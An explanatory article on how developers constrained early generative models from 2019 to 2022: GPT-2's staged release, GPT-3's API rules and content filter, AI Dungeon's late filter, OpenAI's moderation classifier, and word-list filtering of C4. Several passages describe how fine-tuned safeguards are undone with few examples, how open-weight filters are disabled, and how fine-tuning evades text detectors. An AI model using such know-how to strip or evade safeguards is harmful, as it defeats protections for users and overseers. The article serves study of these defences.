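# Safety measures and content constraints in early large generative models

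## What the early generators were and where a developer could intervene

Large generative models are programs that produce new text or images after training on very large collections of existing ones. Between February 2019 and early 2023, they went from research results to widely used products. Text generators included GPT-2 and GPT-3 from the American company OpenAI. Meta's BlenderBot and Google's LaMDA were dialogue systems, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion made images from captions. All of them could produce material their developers did not want, and the developers tried various ways to make such output rarer. These methods are called safety measures, or content constraints when they rule out a particular kind of output, such as nudity.

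### Predicting text and removing noise

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. To train the model, engineers feed it existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjust the model's parameters (also called weights) to make that token slightly more probable. Training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over all the training text.

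OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Both were base models, meaning that they were trained only to imitate their data and their behaviour had not yet been adjusted. A dialogue system generates text in the same way, taking the conversation so far as input and continuing it with a reply.

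Most of the period's best-known image generators used diffusion. During training, engineers blend a known amount of random noise into a picture and train a network to predict that noise, penalizing it by the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and repeats. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) used 150 such steps to produce a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which a second diffusion model enlarged to 256 by 256.

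The caption enters as a further input, so that the predicted noise depends on the words. Nichol and colleagues strengthened its influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance. They blanked out 20% of the captions in an extra round of training, which left them with a model that could predict noise with or without a caption. At each step the software computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

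prediction used = prediction without caption + *s* × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

The number *s*, at least 1, is the guidance scale. Raising it ties the picture more closely to the caption and makes the results less varied. (The first DALL·E, from 2021, and Google's Parti worked differently: they predicted pieces of an image one after another, much as a language model predicts words.)

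### Why imitation carries harm over

Neither training objective distinguishes good sentences or pictures from bad ones. Brown and colleagues list the equal weighting of every token in training as one of GPT-3's limitations. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a model can do very well on its training objective but badly by any social standard, because an accurate imitation of unjust or abusive text is also unjust or abusive. They add that models sometimes exaggerate small biases in the data.

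The training data contained plenty of toxic text for models to imitate. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training text, and 2.1% in an open imitation of that collection, scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's online tool for scoring rude or disrespectful language. OpenAI had already applied a blocklist of words and Reddit forums to GPT-2's data, but at 4.3%, about 340,000 of its 8 million pages would still have counted as toxic.

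Image collections were no cleaner than text collections. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reports that users of the search page for LAION-400M, a public set of about 414 million captioned web images, repeatedly found pornographic and violent pictures after harmless queries. The curators had filtered the set, but by how well each caption matched its picture. GPT-3's developers likewise cut 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes by keeping what resembled high-quality writing, which can still be harmful.

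Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 for gender bias by giving it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and comparing the probabilities of male and female continuations. The male continuation was more probable for 83% of the occupations, and the bias towards men grew when they added the word "competent", as in "The competent detective was a". They concluded that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases".

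### The harms that developers had in mind

Five kinds of harm recur in the safety measures of the period: abuse and hate, sexual and violent content, disinformation, stereotypes, and the exposure of private information. Developers weighed them differently. In 2019, OpenAI worried mostly about deliberate misuse of GPT-2 for misleading news, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. GLIDE's developers feared fake photographs of people, violent pictures and hate symbols. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, drew up the fullest contemporary list, with 21 risks in six areas. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used their taxonomy as its starting framework.

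These harms differ in how they can be detected. An insult or a naked body appears within a single item, so a classifier (a model that scores an item for one property) can look for it. A false news report in calm prose and a leaked telephone number contain no toxic language, so a toxicity classifier would not flag them. Some stereotypes appear only across many outputs, as in Weidinger and colleagues' example of a story generator whose villains are always men, where no single story is objectionable.

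For this reason, a measure built for one harm often leaves others unchanged. For example, before training the small version of GLIDE that they planned to publish, Nichol and colleagues removed pictures of people from the data, along with some violent images and hate symbols. In adversarial testing, they deliberately tried to make the model produce harmful pictures and never got a recognisable human. But the model produced more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and often produced a Western stereotype for "a religious place". Guidance made these biases stronger.

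Google had the same problem with its image generator Imagen. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reports that the developers filtered pornography and toxic language from part of the training data, but the model still tended to show people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender roles in pictures of professions. They decided not to release it to the public. Reducing one harm can also worsen another. Weidinger and colleagues cite findings that methods for reducing toxic language biased models against marginalised groups.

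### Five points of intervention

A developer can change the training data, fine-tune the trained model, adjust the generation process, filter or modify the prompts and outputs that pass through a service, and limit who may use the service and for what. People at the time saw much the same options. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, lists changes to the training data, fine-tuning and a separate filter model among the remedies for bias. Weidinger and colleagues add limited release. They also warn that a harm is not always best treated where it arises, since a later fix is sometimes easier.

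Training-data filtering removes unwanted items before training. This limits what the model can produce, since a model trained on no pornography has little material for generating it. Filtering does not prevent harms that can be produced from harmless material, such as disinformation in ordinary prose, and a developer who discovers a gap afterwards may need a new training run. Later training can also weaken the effect. Parti's developers filtered their main training data heavily against sexual and similar images, then added LAION-400M during fine-tuning because it improved the results. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) reports that the model then generated such images in some contexts.

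Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected dataset, such as good answers or human judgements about which answer is better. It can change a model's manner across many subjects at once and teach it to decline requests. What the base model learned mostly remains. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities, and that a little more training can restore capabilities that seemed to be gone. Fine-tuning may also make the model decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

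With steering, the developer changes how the software turns the model's numbers into output. In a text generator, the software can lower the probability of unwanted tokens before it picks one. In a diffusion model, the guidance formula can push a picture away from a concept as well as towards one. Steering doesn't require retraining the generator, but someone has to specify in advance what to steer away from, and adjusting one token at a time has limited effect on harm that depends on the meaning of a whole passage.

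A prompt filter checks the user's request, and an output filter checks the finished text or picture before the user sees it. Both are separate from the model, so the developer can correct or replace them without changing it, which is convenient when a service is already running. A filter is only as accurate as its classifier or word list, and one that judges each item separately cannot detect a pattern across outputs, such as every picture of a chief executive showing a man.

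Access restrictions and rules of use act on people. A developer can approve customers one by one, forbid certain applications, close accounts, or publish a model in steps from smaller to larger versions (staged release). Of the five points of intervention, this one is best suited to judging a user's purpose, which matters because a phishing message can look exactly like an honest one. It does little for an approved user who encounters abusive output by accident, and nothing about competitors. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that other researchers had the skill to reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

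### What survives once the weights are public

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can use all five points together. When the weights are public, anyone can download, run and alter them, so the user controls the software and can choose whether to use steering and filters. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, judge that anyone with the weights can trivially disable add-on filters, though these still help against accidental misuse and give later developers a starting point. The developer also loses control over access, since nobody can recall the copies. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see what users do.

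Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its safeguards remain when the weights are published, but they are weak. According to Tse and colleagues, training on a small number of harmful examples can undo them, and later users sometimes erode them unintentionally by training on harmless data. Researchers have tried to develop fine-tuning methods that resist tampering, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that others reversed these methods with fewer than 100 examples.

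Filtering the training data is the most durable intervention. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the removed capabilities through fine-tuning as models protected only after training. The Consensus adds that nobody yet knows for which kinds of capability this works. Specialised knowledge of pathogens is rare in web text but insults are common, so the figure may not apply to the harms that worried developers in 2019. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt.

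Nichol and colleagues also found that their filtered GLIDE could still produce some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery when combined with CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. OpenAI had trained CLIP on unfiltered data. The same CLIP model did about as well with another public image generator, so the filtered model's weights added little to what anyone could already make.

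### Recall, precision and the threshold

The same measures apply to filters for training data, prompts and outputs. A classifier typically gives each item a score, say from 0 to 1, and the filter flags as harmful any item that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. A false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags.

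Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 items, of which 1% are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter has a recall of 95% and reduces the harmful share of what passes from 1% to about 0.05%. Of the 59,000 items it flags, 9,500 are harmful, a precision of about 16%. Precision is low because harmful items are rare, so the 5% of harmless items flagged by mistake outnumber the 95% of harmful items flagged correctly. If 10% of the items were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 68%.

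Raising the threshold reduces the number of harmless items wrongly flagged but lets more harmful ones through. Suppose the higher threshold catches only 80% of the harmful items but wrongly flags just 1% of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 45%, and the number of harmful items missed rises from 500 to 2,000. These figures assume people agree on which items are harmful, but people disagree a good deal about what counts as toxic.

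The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Losing a harmless picture from the training data does little harm, and for DALL·E 2 OpenAI favoured recall, reasoning that it could always train a model on more data later but could hardly remove what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of them harmless. In a running service, a false positive can mean a refused request or a wrongly suspected customer. In DALL·E 2's first weeks of use, OpenAI flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, which is a precision of about 30%. The recall is unknown, because calculating it would require a count of the violations among the unflagged images.

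## Restricting access to GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI's first safety measures for large language models were restrictions on access. In 2019 it published GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version. From 2020 it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and decided who could use it and for what. These restrictions did not change what the models had learned. Researchers found in 2020 that GPT-2 could still produce abusive text after a harmless prompt.

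### GPT-2 in four steps

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published a version with 124 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. Its staff estimated that the full model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. They feared that people would use such text for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

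OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the model. It did not use the phrase "too dangerous to release", but that stronger wording spread through the press. A June 2020 IT Pro headline, *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed 'too dangerous to make public'*, is typical, and in 2026 The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributed "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI. The wording affects how readers judge OpenAI's decision to publish the model nine months later. That decision looks reasonable if the company was waiting because it was unsure about the risk, but foolish if it had already declared the model too dangerous.

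In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its position in May and began to speak of a "staged release", a plan to publish successively larger versions.

| 2019 | Version made public | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training text, a simple detector |
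| August | 774 million | First edition of a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In May 2019, OpenAI judged that the second version of GPT-2 carried more risk than the first but much less than the full model, and that many others could already train something similar. In August, it expected to publish the full model within a few months unless its partners' findings or misuse of the third version changed its mind. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release to learn from.

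The partners were research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), the report on the release, includes a summary of the contract. A partner could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and had to report every four weeks. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

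### What the partners and OpenAI found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. Their first survey used stories that a person had picked as the most readable. Respondents found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles.

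Because hand-picking stories had made the models look better, the researchers ran a second survey with 300 stories per version, cleaned up only by a program. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing the full model. The evidence was narrow, since every story continued the first sentence of the same article about a North Korean cargo ship.

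Respondents often noticed errors and explained them away, though one objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but none said they thought the author was a machine.

To study extremist propaganda, the Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works and anarchist writings. They then had each model complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is" about 50 times, and continue from its own last sentence. An analysis of distinctive words and topics separated the outputs clearly by ideology. The outputs sometimes strayed from the argument. The white supremacist model produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one manifesto had set out anti-Christian arguments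 to refute them.

A person with a few documents could fine-tune GPT-2 to promote a cause, and fine-tuning also made its text harder to detect. The researchers tested a small sample with GROVER, a fake-news generator and detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. GROVER recognised far less of the fine-tuned text than of ordinary GPT-2 text, though it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The researchers concluded that even if GROVER flagged only 1 or 2% of an account's posts, an expert would have reason to be suspicious. That holds only if the false-positive rate is well below 1%.

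OpenAI built its own detectors to distinguish GPT-2's output from human text. A simple one, based on the frequencies of words and word pairs, was 88% accurate for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI made the best one by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text. It was about 95% accurate for the largest version.

That figure depended on how the generator picked its tokens. OpenAI trained some detectors on text generated by choosing only among the 40 most probable tokens. These detectors did hardly better than chance on text generated without that restriction. Training on outputs from a more varied sampling method largely solved this problem, but someone could also try to evade detection by fine-tuning the generator. When OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier detector fell to 76%.

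OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to be used alone. It had tested the detector on equal numbers of human and generated texts, but where generated texts are rare, a large share of the texts flagged would be human-written. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended that websites also look at signs outside the text, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an IP address.

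OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. It found talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing and a few explicit plans, but no code or documentation to carry them out. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that forum monitoring can find amateurs but not a competent intelligence service, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

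### The argument over withholding

The case for withholding a model starts from the fact that a developer can publish it later but cannot take it back. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision against the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made forgery easier. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

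*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the site of the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, presented the case for release sympathetically. It left open whether OpenAI should have released the model, but said that the arguments for release had received too little careful attention.

One of those arguments was that others could build the same thing. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew by August of five groups that had replicated the full model. That month, two graduate students at Brown University who had no background in language modelling published a similar model, partly to prove it was possible. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use because the work was so easy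 to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent.

OpenAI had hoped only to slow imitators down, and it gained about six months before the Brown students' release. Solaiman and colleagues also pointed to developers who had become more cautious, including the developers of GROVER, who also released their model in steps. They conceded that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and published the smaller versions, secrecy could not stop a determined group from copying it.

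Researchers also complained that they could not check OpenAI's results without the code and training details. The partnerships solved this problem only for the few researchers who took part. Each contract took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues worried that private sharing would disadvantage researchers who could not afford to train such models themselves.

GROVER's developers argued that publishing a generator helps people defend against it, because their largest model recognised GROVER's own output with 92% accuracy. OpenAI's experiments weakened that argument by showing that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. Researchers need samples of a generator's output to train such a detector, but not necessarily the generator itself, and OpenAI had published samples of GPT-2's output in May.

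Some researchers dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt. The outcome can't settle that charge, but the publicity did have a downside, as OpenAI believed that press attention had prompted much of the forum talk about misuse. The lack of visible misuse over nine months doesn't settle the argument either, because it would be expected both if GPT-2 was never very dangerous and if the delay worked.

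The argument returned in spring 2026, when Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could fix the flaws first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had been OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release. On 9 June, Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

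Critics later saw GPT-2 as the start of a pattern in which AI companies warn about a model and then release it. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus wrote that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and released the model anyway, and he cited 2019 as the precedent. The same day, AbuAssar (2026) posted an old essay, *GPT-2: Too Dangerous To Release*, to the programmers' forum Hacker News. One commenter there thought caution had been more reasonable in 2019, when nobody knew what fluent text generators would do, and called the warning about Mythos a marketing gimmick. Another asked what a company could publish that readers would accept as sincere.

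The Decoder drew the opposite lesson, that GPT-2 had established that a laboratory need not release everything and there was now much better reason to hold back. OpenAI had predicted misuse from sample texts, whereas Anthropic could point to thousands of serious vulnerabilities and to 181 working exploits in a Firefox test where its previous model had produced two. The developer Simon Willison agreed both that calling a model too dangerous is good advertising and that the caution was probably warranted in this case. Anthropic had said in the spring that it meant to release such models once it had developed safeguards, so the June release doesn't by itself show that the warning was insincere.

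### GPT-3 as a hosted service

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it offered the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few customers could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access.

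At first OpenAI gave access only to selected developers, who could experiment but needed approval before offering an application to the public. Reviewers asked what the application did, who would use it, how open-ended and risky it was, and what the developer would do about misuse. On the approval form, which Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* describes, they also asked for a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and plans for growth.

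The reviewers' main concern was how freely users could generate text, since an application that produces unlimited text from any prompt can be used for spam as well as for fiction. OpenAI preferred applications that kept to one topic, limited the length of inputs and outputs, or had a person check the text before anyone used it. It also required measures such as user verification and rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can make in a given time. It banned harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Chatbots needed a clear business purpose or benefit to users, as a developers' forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, explains. By late 2021, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*, the content rules also excluded political and sexually explicit material.

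The API returned GPT-3's text unfiltered. OpenAI supplied a separate output filter for free, and developers were responsible for using it. The filter, also a language model, took a finished passage from the developer's software and returned a single token: 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. Developers had to block passages labelled 2 unless OpenAI granted an exception. The filter's setup confused some developers. In *Applying the content filter*, a company founder read that the output should be one token long and worried that the application could write only one word.

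Replying to Giada in *How does the content filter work?*, OpenAI said that the filter erred on the side of caution. To limit false positives, developers checked the probability of label 2, which the API reported as a natural logarithm. If the value was below −0.355, a probability of about 70%, the software used whichever of the other labels was more probable.

One developer reported a failure of this rule in *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*. The filter had labelled a passage about the Japanese words for mouse, bird, deer and sheep as 2, with a log probability of −0.3544. That is 70.16%, just above the 70.12% threshold, so the passage counted as unsafe. Someone who had the rule backwards replied that the passage was fine. Its content was harmless, but the software would still have blocked it.

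OpenAI relaxed advance approval as it came to rely more on monitoring. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list, citing progress with safeguards. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies*, from October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval, and from November they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI would instead look for violations with automated and manual checks.

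### AI Dungeon and a filter that came late

AI Dungeon had users before it had a content filter. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched the text adventure game in December 2019 with GPT-2 and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. Players typed what their character did or said, and the model wrote what happened next. Although this design was very open-ended, OpenAI exempted Latitude from the filters it required of most customers, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

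Sexual content had been a problem from the start. Some players sought it out, while others complained that the game introduced it unprompted, for instance when they tried to mount a dragon. In the game's early months, players reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that blocked suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotic writing because the model used euphemisms instead.

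In April 2021, about nine months after AI Dungeon moved to GPT-3, a new OpenAI monitoring system revealed that some players were prompting the game to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI demanded immediate action, and Latitude, the game's developer, switched on a new filter within weeks. Players soon complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning. A filter that reacts to a child's age near other suspicious words will make this kind of mistake. Wired reported the complaints but did not give an error rate.

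Players were at least as angry about privacy as about the false positives. Latitude planned to have staff read flagged stories, which players had regarded as private. Many of those stories were sexual but involved only adults, which the rules still allowed. A player who had found a security flaw that exposed all the stories analysed 188,000 of them and found sexually explicit words in 31%. Because so much permitted material was similar to the forbidden kind, even a fairly accurate filter would have sent reviewers many stories that broke no rule. Utah Business reported that the game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6.

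OpenAI then ended the exemption and required Latitude to use its filter. Few people disputed the ban on sexual content involving children, but players objected that a company had begun inspecting private writing after leaving it largely alone for more than a year. If OpenAI had applied its ordinary rules in July 2020, players would have known the limits when they began using GPT-3.

### Expected and observed misuse

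OpenAI had designed its rules mainly around political disinformation. After nearly two years of running the service, it reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. The kinds of misuse it had underestimated included spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

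OpenAI limited how much text an application could generate at once because past influence campaigns had used long articles. A pilot study of longer outputs showed that the limit had little effect on policy violations. The company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. A rate limit would address those posts better than a cap on length, and it also helped customers control their spending.

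OpenAI also admitted mistakes. It had treated GPT-3 as an internal research project during development and had filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have. It had been slow to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy. Existing academic tests did not help much, because they often covered a single kind of bias or grouped everything under toxicity, and their prompts did not resemble what customers typed.

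Only OpenAI could see the traffic, so its account of misuse is valuable, but outsiders could not check it. The company did not break down misuse by type or estimate how much it had missed. Spammers are easy to notice because they send many similar messages, while a careful propagandist would try to look like an ordinary customer. The evidence therefore shows that crude misuse was more common than OpenAI had expected, but not that influence operations were rare.

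### Building a better classifier

In August 2022 OpenAI gave its API customers a new classifier to replace this mix of defences with something more accurate. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced it in *New and improved content moderation tooling* as a free service for checking text generated through the API. Their technical paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), describes how they built it.

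The developers began by defining what the classifier should detect. The five main categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the first three each had a severe subcategory: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. The definitions also covered acceptable content, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to criticise it. To build the classifier, the developers adapted a small GPT model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with eight small networks, one to score each category and subcategory.

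Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so people labelling random prompts would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. The developers therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. They selected some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They then retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process.

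In an experiment with three rounds of active selection, about 40% of the selected texts were harmful, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. A random batch of 2,000 texts would contain fewer than one hateful threat on average, while an actively selected batch would contain about 13.

Careless labelling is also hard to notice when harmful texts are rare, because someone who marks everything as harmless will agree with an auditor almost all the time. For each category, the auditors therefore checked ten texts that a labeller had marked as harmful, to find false positives, and ten that the classifier had scored as probably harmful, to find misses. The developers also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. When the scores contradicted the labels, auditors examined a sample, and if more than 30% of those labels were wrong, people relabelled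 all the disputed texts.

Early versions of the classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. To correct this, the developers wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. The classifier could then learn that neither an identity nor an insult is hateful on its own. The developers measured the effect by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of test items that are harmful.

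A version of the classifier trained only on public data scored 0.42 for hate on text from OpenAI's customers. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples, including the templates, raised this to 0.55, and 60,000 labelled texts from customers raised it to 0.84. For self-harm, the three scores were 0.06, 0.09 and 0.62. Customers' prompts were longer than the tweets and comments in public datasets and often contained worked examples, so public data was poor training for classifying them. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up this source of training data.

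Before they had those labels, Markov and colleagues tried to bridge the gap with a method called domain adversarial training. A second network, the critic, tries to tell public text from customers' text by using the classifier's internal features. The classifier learns to label correctly while leaving the critic little to work with. In simplified form it minimises

classification error + 0.01 × (largest difference the critic finds between the two kinds of text)

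With public labels alone, this raised the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28. Once labelled customer text was available, it added only about 0.01.

The developers then compared the classifier with Perspective API, the standard tool of the period.

| Test data | Category | Perspective API | OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set | Hate | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's public test set | Violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
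| TweetEval (tweets) | Hate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Stormfront (extremist forum) | Hate | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Jigsaw comments | Insult | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Jigsaw comments | Toxic | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Each tool did well on data labelled according to its own definitions. OpenAI's tool had no category for toxicity, so the last row compares it on something it was not designed to detect. The tweets and the extremist forum are the fairest tests because neither was in OpenAI's training data, and the OpenAI tool had only a small advantage on them.

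The classifier still had weaknesses. The word "gay" could raise the hate score, "her" could raise the sexual score, and misspellings such as "D3ath" could mislead it. Only about 5% of its training texts were in languages other than English, and the developers had not rigorously tested it in those languages. OpenAI introduced a successor in September 2024 and evaluated it on the same kinds of data. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the service is still free and now checks images as well as text, but not audio.

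## Filtering and steering toxic text, 2019 to 2021

While OpenAI controlled who could use GPT-2 and GPT-3, other researchers tried to make language models write less toxic text. Some removed toxic documents before training, some further trained existing models on nontoxic text, and others changed how each token was chosen during generation. By late 2021, these methods had brought automatic toxicity scores close to zero for text generated from harmless prompts. But the classifiers they relied on often misclassified harmless text by or about minorities as toxic, and the models became worse at predicting such text.

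### The word list used to clean C4

The simplest training-data filter is a list of banned words. Google researchers used one to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages on which they trained a language model called T5. They started from the pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, had collected in April 2019, and removed fragments, placeholder text and pages in other languages. They also removed every page that contained any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) counted 403 entries on the list, which includes "sex" and "nudity" but also "tied up" and "make me some".

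Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages and 42 billion of 198 billion tokens. On average, the removed pages were more than three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues then sorted a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read a sample of 50, they found that 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or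 dating. Most removals in that sample fitted the list's purpose, but a model trained on the remaining pages would be exposed to fewer examples of these words in ordinary use.

The list also removed some dialects more than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets. By this estimate, the list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining pages. The removal rate implies that its share was only about 0.11% before filtering, so the list worsened a shortage that mostly had other causes.

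A lot of toxic text also got past the list, since people can write hatefully without swearing. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) found that 0.6% of C4's pages still scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API. This is far below the 4.3% in GPT-2's training text, but it amounts to more than two million pages. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web text.

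In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the start-up Cohere tried to judge whole pages instead. They wrote short hateful statements and appended each to the opening of every page. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters then computed how probable the statement was after that opening. A high probability suggested that the page expressed similar views.

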